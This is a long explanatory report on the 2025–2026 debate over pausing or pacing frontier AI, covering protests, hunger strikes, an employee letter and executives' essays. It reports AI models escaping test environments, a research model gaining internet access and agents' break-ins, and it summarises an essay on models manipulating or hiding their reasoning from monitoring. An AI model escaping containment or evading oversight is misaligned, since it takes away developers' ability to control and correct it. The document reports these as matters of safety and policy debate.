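When the moderator asked about definitions, Tegmark said a law would not need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to convince independent experts that their systems would not cause them. Requirements would be light for weak systems and much stricter for powerful ones, just as regulators examine a new opioid more closely than a cough medicine. He thought nobody could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, so its development would stop without a special ban, perhaps for 20 years, while useful tools continued to improve.

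His example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The American regulator refused to approve the drug, and most of the roughly 10,000 children it harmed were born elsewhere, so the true history supports his argument for requiring approval better than his version did.

Ball replied that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. He also doubted that it would stay limited to catastrophes. He said he would not be worried if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, since the judges would keep approving models. But he thought a real regulator would also come under pressure to consider jobs and the interests of established industries, and might block a beneficial GPT-7 for those reasons. He argued that regulators also build old assumptions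 into their rules. For example, the American drug regulator tests treatments on large groups of patients, so it is poorly suited to modern cancer treatments designed for one person.

Ball preferred to wait for evidence, and had changed his own mind in response to it. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill about catastrophic cyberattacks and biological weapons, because he did not think the models of the time were heading towards such abilities. He said then that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would make him reconsider. OpenAI released one, o1, that autumn, and he later supported a narrower bill, SB 53. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, but that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

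Tegmark agreed that societies had learned to regulate cars and fire through accidents, but argued that this approach stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many. He included both hydrogen bombs and superintelligence in that category. Ball partly agreed, saying that if a model helped someone cause a pandemic, lawsuits could bankrupt its developer and still cover only a fraction of the damage. But he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

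Their estimates of the danger explain much of the disagreement. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies can release superintelligence without approval. He cited a paper he had written with three students, in which one proposed method of control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one method, so his estimate is also poorly supported. For anyone who accepts Ball's figure, the side effects of regulation are almost the only thing that matters, but that is no longer true if the chance is even 1%.

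Ball is least convincing when he relies on the companies. He suspected no leading developer would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, and that the developer would probably call the authorities. This assumes the developer would notice the danger in time. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents also did harm before anyone had decided to release a system.

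Those break-ins count just as much against Tegmark's proposal, because requiring approval before release would not have prevented them. If one failure could be irreversible, a developer also cannot test superintelligence on a few volunteers first, as drug companies test medicines. Ball rightly complained that Tegmark had spent little of the debate defending the prohibition itself. The statement would prohibit development, but Tegmark mostly defended requiring a licence for release. He never answered Ball's question about the monopoly, which was who could build the systems that researchers need to study during Tegmark's 20 years of waiting.

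Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could do much of that research until governments lifted the halt. This would avoid a monopoly on building superintelligence, but it would require the kind of international authority that Ball feared.

Mowshowitz summarised Ball's choice as either building superintelligence almost as soon as it becomes possible or accepting a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Ball had shown that a badly designed ban could be dangerous, but not that every ban would be, or that the first option was safer. As a middle option, he said that if critics could specify tests that would reassure them, he would support making those tests a standard, and he thought the laboratories would probably run them without a law. By July 2026 he was working at OpenAI, and he signed the request for pacing tools.

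## Which former laboratory employees joined or backed protests?

Daniel Kokotajlo did governance research at OpenAI until 2024, and in 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, a claim Fortune (2025) repeated the following January. His group, the AI Futures Project, now wants the United States and China to slow down together. But the organisers of the 2026 marches did not name him as a speaker, and he may never have attended a march.

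| Relation to the protests | Former employees |
|---|---|
| Took part | Some people at the San Francisco march of March 2026, not identified |
| Backed a ban or a slowdown, with no reported part in a protest | Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI), Geoffrey Hinton (Google) |
| Criticised the companies on leaving, without asking for a halt | Jan Leike and Steven Adler (both OpenAI) |

Protesters treated Hinton as an ally before he joined calls for a slower pace in September 2026. The writer Robin Sloan captioned one of his photographs "Geoff Hinton, here in spirit" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026).

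Leike blamed OpenAI's neglect of safety for his departure, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI could have addressed that complaint by giving safety more staff and attention without halting development. Adler, who was later involved in the employees' letter on pacing tools, called the race a risky gamble when he left. A resignation alone is even weaker evidence of support for a halt. Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly helped drive Altman's brief removal in 2023, had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025.

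### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Dario Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, but two weeks later the company had not responded publicly. Futurism reported that Reichstadter lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days.

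A few days after Reichstadter started his hunger strike, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi, a former AI researcher, had studied at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Particle's *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*. He asked for less than Reichstadter did, wanting DeepMind to promise to halt development if the other companies halted too. Trazzi fainted within about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued.

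Reichstadter wanted Anthropic's employees, as well as its managers, to stop what he called their reckless actions. He told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity. Someone who had recently left the company and still had friends there would have found this message hard to support.

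Many people who shared the strikers' fears doubted their methods. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that a hunger strike can work either by coercing its target or by attracting attention. The commenter ruled out coercion and expected almost all the attention to come from people who already agreed, and so thought the strike closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The prediction about attention was at least partly wrong, since Trazzi listed coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*.

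Another critic argued that a hunger strike makes its target a villain if he refuses. This critic also thought the other companies would almost certainly not agree to stop unless the US government made them, so DeepMind would do better to ask the government to stop everyone. Trazzi replied that he had not called Hassabis a villain and that the promise was reasonable to ask for.

Trazzi says that current DeepMind employees supported the strike internally, but he did not name them, and their support was not public. He also believes the strike influenced Hassabis, who said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a pause if everyone else paused. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi noted that he had released a documentary a couple of weeks earlier and that friends at DeepMind had sent him many comments on it. The film had 87,000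 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, or less than two minutes a view. The small audience would not matter if it included Hassabis's colleagues, but the main evidence that the film influenced him is its timing, and he could have reached the same view without it.

### London, February 2026

The first large march of 2026 took place in London on 28 February. Its main organisers were Pull the Plug, a new British group, and PauseAI, a campaign founded in the Netherlands in 2023. PauseAI took its name from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, and the institute is its largest single funder. The organisers asked the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

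PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also put the peak at about 300, and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march. PauseAI's previous London protest, in summer 2025, drew a few dozen people. Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) reported that the organisers billed the 2026 march as the largest protest of its kind yet.

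PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but other speakers had different concerns. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI and talked about corporate power. Marchers told Transformer they were worried about data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work. Some who had come because of extinction felt that general hostility to technology companies had drawn attention away from it. Transformer did not describe any speaker as a former laboratory employee. Many people who have worked on AI are enthusiastic about most of its uses, and by joining a march like this one they would seem to endorse much more than a pause.

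### San Francisco, March 2026

Three weeks later Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, held a march in San Francisco with a narrower message. It took place on Saturday 21 March, as the group had advertised and as Campbell (2026) reported the next day in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026) incorrectly gives the date as 22 March.

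Estimates of the march's size also differ. Campbell wrote of "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) put the number at nearly 200. David Krueger, who spoke at the march, implied about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. The marchers walked for over an hour, from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. They had a police escort, which one marcher called friendly and professional in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. None of the three companies responded publicly.

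The best evidence that former insiders took part is Dada's report of "former AI lab employees" at the march, though she does not name them or say how many there were or where they had worked. Futurism, citing another outlet, mentioned "former tech industry workers", which could include people who had never worked on AI. It also wrongly described the march as a call for a complete stop to AI development.

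The people who organised the protests or spoke at them are much better documented, and most of them came from activism or universities.

| Protester | Part in the protests | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Hunger strike; co-founder of Stop AI | Climate and abortion-rights activism |
| Michaël Trazzi | Hunger strike; organiser of Stop the AI Race | AI research and film-making |
| Holly Elmore | Head of PauseAI US | Evolutionary biology and animal welfare |
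| Harry Atkinson | Co-founder of Pull the Plug | Story editing for films |
| Frieda Lurken | Co-founder of Pull the Plug | Co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group |
| Nate Soares | Speaker in San Francisco | Engineering at Google, then MIRI |
| David Krueger | Speaker in San Francisco | Academic alignment research |
| Will Fithian | Speaker in San Francisco | Professor of statistics at Berkeley |

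Soares comes closest to being a former laboratory employee, but he was an engineer at Google, not a researcher at its AI laboratory. Published accounts of Reichstadter's and Trazzi's careers mention no job at a frontier company.

Krueger thought Fithian's speech was the best of the day. Fithian had come straight from his son's birthday party, and imagined telling him years later about the adults who had protested so that he could grow up. Krueger thought most of the crowd believed AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. People with that belief had mostly stayed away from PauseAI's protests. He did not know why they came to this one, but suspected the timing and branding had helped.

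He also noticed that almost everyone there knew someone else going, and he compared recruiting protesters to getting friends to come and hear your band. If he is right, organisers are more likely to recruit former laboratory staff through personal contacts than through leaflets or news coverage.

### Why a conditional pause suits former insiders

Laboratory staff can support a conditional pause and still believe that a company that stops alone lets a less careful developer take the lead. They also don't have to say, as Reichstadter's demands implied, that their former colleagues are wrong to work while others race.

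The company's leaders may already have said something similar. When it announced a second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) cited Hassabis's remark at Davos and one by Amodei that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. It added that OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to general AI. The group also complained that Anthropic had quietly dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. A former employee could therefore present the march as a request that the companies stand by what they had said.

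Sloan joined the second march because it had an objective that the companies could conceivably meet. He would have stayed at home if its message had simply been that AI is bad. He thought Anthropic was already close to accepting that objective. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had written that if developers could verify one another's behaviour, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" once others near the frontier did so.

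Trazzi replied to statements of this kind that expecting to do something is not committing to it. The sentence also depends on a verification system that nobody has built, whereas the marchers wanted the promise first. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, it would be possible to enforce one. That order makes some sense, because executives who have all promised publicly can no longer blame their rivals' unwillingness. But the promises would not provide any verification or bind a company that refused to make one.

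### After the attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, three weeks after the march, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and posted nothing more. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

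It was the second scare for OpenAI's staff in five months. In November 2025 the company had told them to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Sam Kirchner, who had founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner disappeared after a dispute within Stop AI in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

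Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Elmore had earlier expelled them from PauseAI because they wanted to engage in civil disobedience.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the existence of protest groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members had become worried about being associated with the attack. She thought nonviolent organising mattered more than ever because it gave people an alternative to violence.

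Sizemore was talking about activists. The evidence on whether the attack put off laboratory insiders is indirect and inconclusive. Before the next march, on 11 July, *You should come to The AI Protest* appealed to employees of the companies it targeted. The post addressed their likely worries about careers, photographs, hypocrisy and marching with radicals. Californian law gives employees' political activity some protection, though the post acknowledged that the risk was not zero. It suggested that employees agree to come if enough colleagues did, because each person would attract less attention in a group of ten. It also argued that laboratory staff, unlike nurses and artists, could credibly say that they were building the technology and still wanted it slowed.

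The post warned readers that some marchers would shout "Quit Your Job" but did not mention the attack. Perhaps the attack was not a major worry by July, or the writer preferred not to remind anyone of it.

Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and Sloan estimated the crowd in the low hundreds, so overall attendance did not collapse. Scott Alexander had predicted that about half the marchers would come from AI safety circles and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres. If he was right, roughly 100 people from AI safety circles marched in July, fewer than in March. The attack might explain some of that drop, but so might the summer date or the novelty wearing off.

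In September, just after Altman and Amodei called for government help with pacing, Trazzi changed his demand. He now wanted San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city, and he invited company employees to join the protest. His earlier demand had been easy for insiders to support because it made a pause conditional on what other developers did, but the new one had no such condition. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters on the morning of 17 September. Trazzi had called the march at short notice.

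About two dozen people also gathered outside OpenAI on 20 October during a walkout in 50 American cities, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions, organised the walkout to demand a freeze while Congress wrote rules. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke. Irreplaceable's web page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted a statement that AI could kill all humans. Fortune (2026) attributes those words to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote them in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, and the quotation does not show that he had joined the organisers.

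## How far did staff and executives at the laboratories move in 2026?

Far more laboratory employees signed a letter in 2026 than joined a march. Staff from rival companies published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

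The word "automated" narrows the request. The signatories were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, which the leading companies believed might be close. In the full text, which thezvi reproduced, they warned that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not say what the tools should be or what would justify using them.

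Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, thought the signatories probably wanted people to draft a treaty that both the United States and China would have reasons to sign, discuss it seriously with China, and invent ways for each country to check on the other. He admitted he had no idea what the signatories actually thought. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, said the idea of pacing the frontier still needed much more clarity.

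### Who organised the letter and who signed it

Scott Alexander gave most of the credit for the campaign to two AI safety groups, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, whose staff include the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander mentioned a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the campaign and let the safety groups front it so that it would look spontaneous and raise fewer problems under competition law. He gave this a 30% chance of being true. Altman's remark supports the claim that OpenAI was involved, but it doesn't show that the company started the campaign.

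On the first evening the list had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and the rest stayed anonymous. It had grown to 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic employed 533 of the first 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. thezvi quoted a slightly later count that compared signatures with LinkedIn employee numbers. By that measure, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

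Most employees at each company did not sign, at least on the first day. Some may have disagreed, but many had probably not been asked, and the LinkedIn totals include people who have nothing to do with research. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed.

Amodei's name appeared only after the letter was published. Alexander guessed that he had waited so that his employees would not feel pressured, or that the organisers had kept him out of it until then. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were not on the list when Alexander wrote, and hardly anyone from Musk's xAI seemed to have signed. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The March 2023 pause letter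 had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that also used the words "at some point".

### What signatories added in their own words

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and some went much further than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closest to endorsing a halt. He wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". He did not ask for the ban yet, but argued that nobody could build the necessary trust and infrastructure at short notice, so governments should start building them now.

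David Clyde, who works on the initial training of OpenAI's models, said he was "quite afraid of all paths I see" without a negotiated slowdown soon. Leo Gao compared the AI race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate to slow it down. At Anthropic, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell said the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz worried that his employer, Google, was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race.

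Others described problems that more time would help solve, but did not say it was time to slow down. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of that work every month. He did not know where this would stop, so he thought it prudent to be able to slow down. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at the company, said that safety teams already had to rush every few months to prevent new risks, and would eventually face a problem that took longer to solve.

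Several signatories were wary of pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted anyone who did try it to follow a plan instead of improvising in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called it "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few people, and wanted time to design one that would not. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Grace Atwood wanted companies to redirect effort to safety research, and wrote that slowing down did not mean doing less research and development.

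The signatories included people who wanted a slowdown within months and people who hoped one would never happen. The comments can't show how many held each view, because only about 6% of signatories wrote one, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to comment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That fits most of the comments, though not Clyde's.

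Some signatories thought the list of names mattered more than the request. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing mechanisms for doing so without waiting for the government. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the different laboratories, and in both China and the United States, can see that the others also think they need to slow down. The letter created some of this common knowledge among American companies but almost none between the two countries, because its signatories work overwhelmingly for American firms.

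Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic referred readers to his March essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wrote that the hard questions were whether restraint was feasible in practice and whether particular forms of it were desirable. He was more hopeful about regulation within one country than about international agreements, but fairly pessimistic about both. Still, he did not want anyone to dismiss extraordinary efforts, because political will might change dramatically once AI began to transform the world.

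### How supporters of a halt read the letter

Alexander was delighted by the letter, which he called a major landmark in the efforts of MIRI, the protest groups and the AI Futures Project. He particularly congratulated Yudkowsky, who had committed to campaigning for a pause when the idea seemed crazy. The idea had now gone mainstream, though Alexander acknowledged that this might have happened without Yudkowsky. He expected the letter to make a slowdown respectable to discuss and to give think tanks an endorsement they could show policymakers. Everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic could also see from it that their bosses would not object to such views.

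Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that countries would agree to slow down together, though he stressed that his numbers were guesses. Alexander calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". It opens with the claim that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares thought this a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. He also objected to the references to security measures and oversight, because they suggested that ordinary precautions could contain a self-improving superintelligence.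 In his version, society might need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Alexander summarised this as a complaint that the letter was too little and too late, and told Soares to "take the W", or accept the win. His summary was a little unfair, because Soares had also written that he was glad the statement existed, that it was progress, and that he was thankful for the work behind it.

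Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the organisers were right not to use it, because the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. MIRI had faced the same choice and decided against softening its message for politicians. The letter attracted far more laboratory employees than any earlier statement that asked for more, which supports the organisers' tactics. It is weaker support for Alexander's idea that the pause campaign had been vindicated, because Sawyer and Song signed the letter while doubting that anyone should ever use the tools it asked for.

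A reader of Mowshowitz's blog doubted that the letter would achieve anything. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, whereas this one was meant to change the policy of a government that did not want to give international bodies control over important technology. The reader added that physicists had opposed nuclear weapons in the same way, with little effect. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials know that they cannot judge what is important in AI, and a credible public signal gives them cover to act.

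### Pachocki expects slowdowns

By September the debate had shifted to when somebody should slow down. In August thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI had been training and supervising its models. On 4 September a group of state legislators urged AI companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The legislators, who had led the drafting of what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

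Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on the company's website. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared minimum safety standards that developers had to meet before building anything stronger. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

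Pachocki's reasons were technical. Developers can align a model by rewarding good behaviour during training, but it may not behave as well in situations its training did not cover. They can also teach it good values through carefully chosen text, but if they then train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to fit whatever it is trying to do. Pachocki had no satisfactory theory of when the values would hold, and did not expect one soon without help from stronger AI.

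OpenAI had relied heavily on monitoring the reasoning its models write out before they act. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He thought these problems might be solvable, but that progress in AI would increasingly have to wait for confidence in monitoring.

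Pachocki recommended slowing AI development rather than stopping it, and using increasingly automated research to improve safety. He thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence, for instance to secure computer systems against other AI. He also believed that advances in alignment had usually come from the same work that made models more capable. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think greatly accelerating such research was right for the field as a whole.

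His proposal could still lead to something close to a halt. He wanted authorities to make the safety bars widely mandatory, and auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. It would then be illegal to continue if nobody could meet the bars. He did not say where they would be set, and how close his position is to MIRI's depends on that. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, found it striking that even people at the top of the industry were coming to agree on a slowdown, but expected the international part to be a challenge.

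### One researcher resigned and two confirmed his warning

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced that he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had worked on the initial training of models for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Most reports, including one by PBS (2026), date his announcement to Tuesday 8 September, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates it to the day before.

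Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake.

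In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that colleagues sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

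Coxon urged other researchers to speak up but did not call on them to resign. Nolan wrote that he wanted employees to follow his lead, and quoted him asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving. He also asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind (Fortune, 2026). The question implies that they should refuse to start until they have that understanding, which is a condition for going ahead rather than an outright halt. The quoted passages do not mention a treaty, a ban or a pause.

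His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, but some journalists thought it contained little. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told Fortune, fairly, that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he had revealed nothing private about what they did.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed under their own names what Coxon had said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said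 researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

Hubinger and Marks gave the public better evidence than Coxon had, because they were then responsible for safety at the company and had more to lose by embarrassing it. They confirmed that they too took the danger seriously, but they disagreed with Coxon about what to do and did not call for a halt. Both had apparently concluded, like many safety researchers before them, that they could do more good by staying.

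### Amodei's essay and the executives who agreed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, and added that progress would still seem fast. Over the previous few months, he had come to believe that investing in safety was not enough and that developers also had to give safety work time to catch up, partly because AI had advanced so rapidly since about the summer.

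Amodei had been moving in this direction since June. Early that month, Anthropic said that being able to slow or pause frontier development would benefit the world. It asked only for the option, though Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* made this sound like a request for a slowdown. A few days later, Amodei argued that the government should require safety tests and be able to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would affect which finished models a company could deploy. In July he signed the request for pacing tools. The September essay was the first of these statements in which he wanted capabilities to improve more slowly immediately.

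He proposed to start by giving outside evaluators the same access to each leading laboratory that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and eventually a global agreement would include China. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

The other leading executives agreed within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He had already told reporters in July that it was in everyone's interest to pace AI as models became more capable. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also wrote that he agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing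 Down A.I. Development*).

None of this amounted to a halt. The main statements of the summer and autumn can be compared by what they would stop.

| Who | What they asked for | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Government help in developing tools for pacing | Nothing yet |
| Carroll | The same tools, in case the world soon wants a slowdown or an indefinite ban | Nothing yet, but possibly everything later |
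| Clyde | A negotiated slowdown in the near future | Nothing, but work would slow |
| Amodei, supported by Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Slower improvement of AI capabilities, starting now | Nothing, but work would slow |
| Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety bars | Any work that failed to meet the bars |
| Coxon | Researchers who call for different conditions | Left open |
| Hubinger and Marks | No new policy | Nothing |

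The executives moved further between July and September than most of them had in the previous three years. Only Musk had signed the March 2023 pause letter, but all four now agreed in public that the frontier was moving too fast. It is hard to tell whether executives have kept a promise to slow down unless they say by how much. Musk's three words committed xAI to nothing that an outsider could check. Altman's promise about evaluators was more specific, but a company could keep it and still train models as fast as before.

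Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were making the risks worse, but disagreed about who should decide the pace. He did not want the industry to police itself, least of all guided by the company he thought was winning the race.

### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped some of its training. Altman said in July that the company had paused training after its models broke out, but Alexander noted that he did not say whether this meant one model or all of them. Axios later described it as a pause of parts of OpenAI's frontier development. In August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

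The most extensive pause came after Amodei's essay. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had since resumed frontier training without a live internet connection. Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents, according to Nolan.

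These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without waiting for its rivals. But they were responses to particular failures, and each company decided for itself when to start again, so they are not evidence that either had adopted a slower pace in general. OpenAI also had some discretion over what counted as a reason to stop. Under its safety policy, it promises to halt development if a model reaches "critical", the highest level of risk. Several outside experts thought that the July incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month.

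Meanwhile, OpenAI kept producing stronger models. Three days before Pachocki's essay appeared, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap. It had already begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, nine days before the essay. The day the essay came out, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days later it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This was the kind of progress Pachocki was worried about, so it is consistent with his essay, though someone who had read only the essay might have expected OpenAI to be making less of it.

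Both companies also planned to go public. As of early September, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as soon as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list at more than $1 trillion, probably the following year. Nolan pointed out that they would have to disclose their business risks to investors, perhaps including the risk to human existence. Slowing down would also be more expensive once they had promised investors rapid growth.

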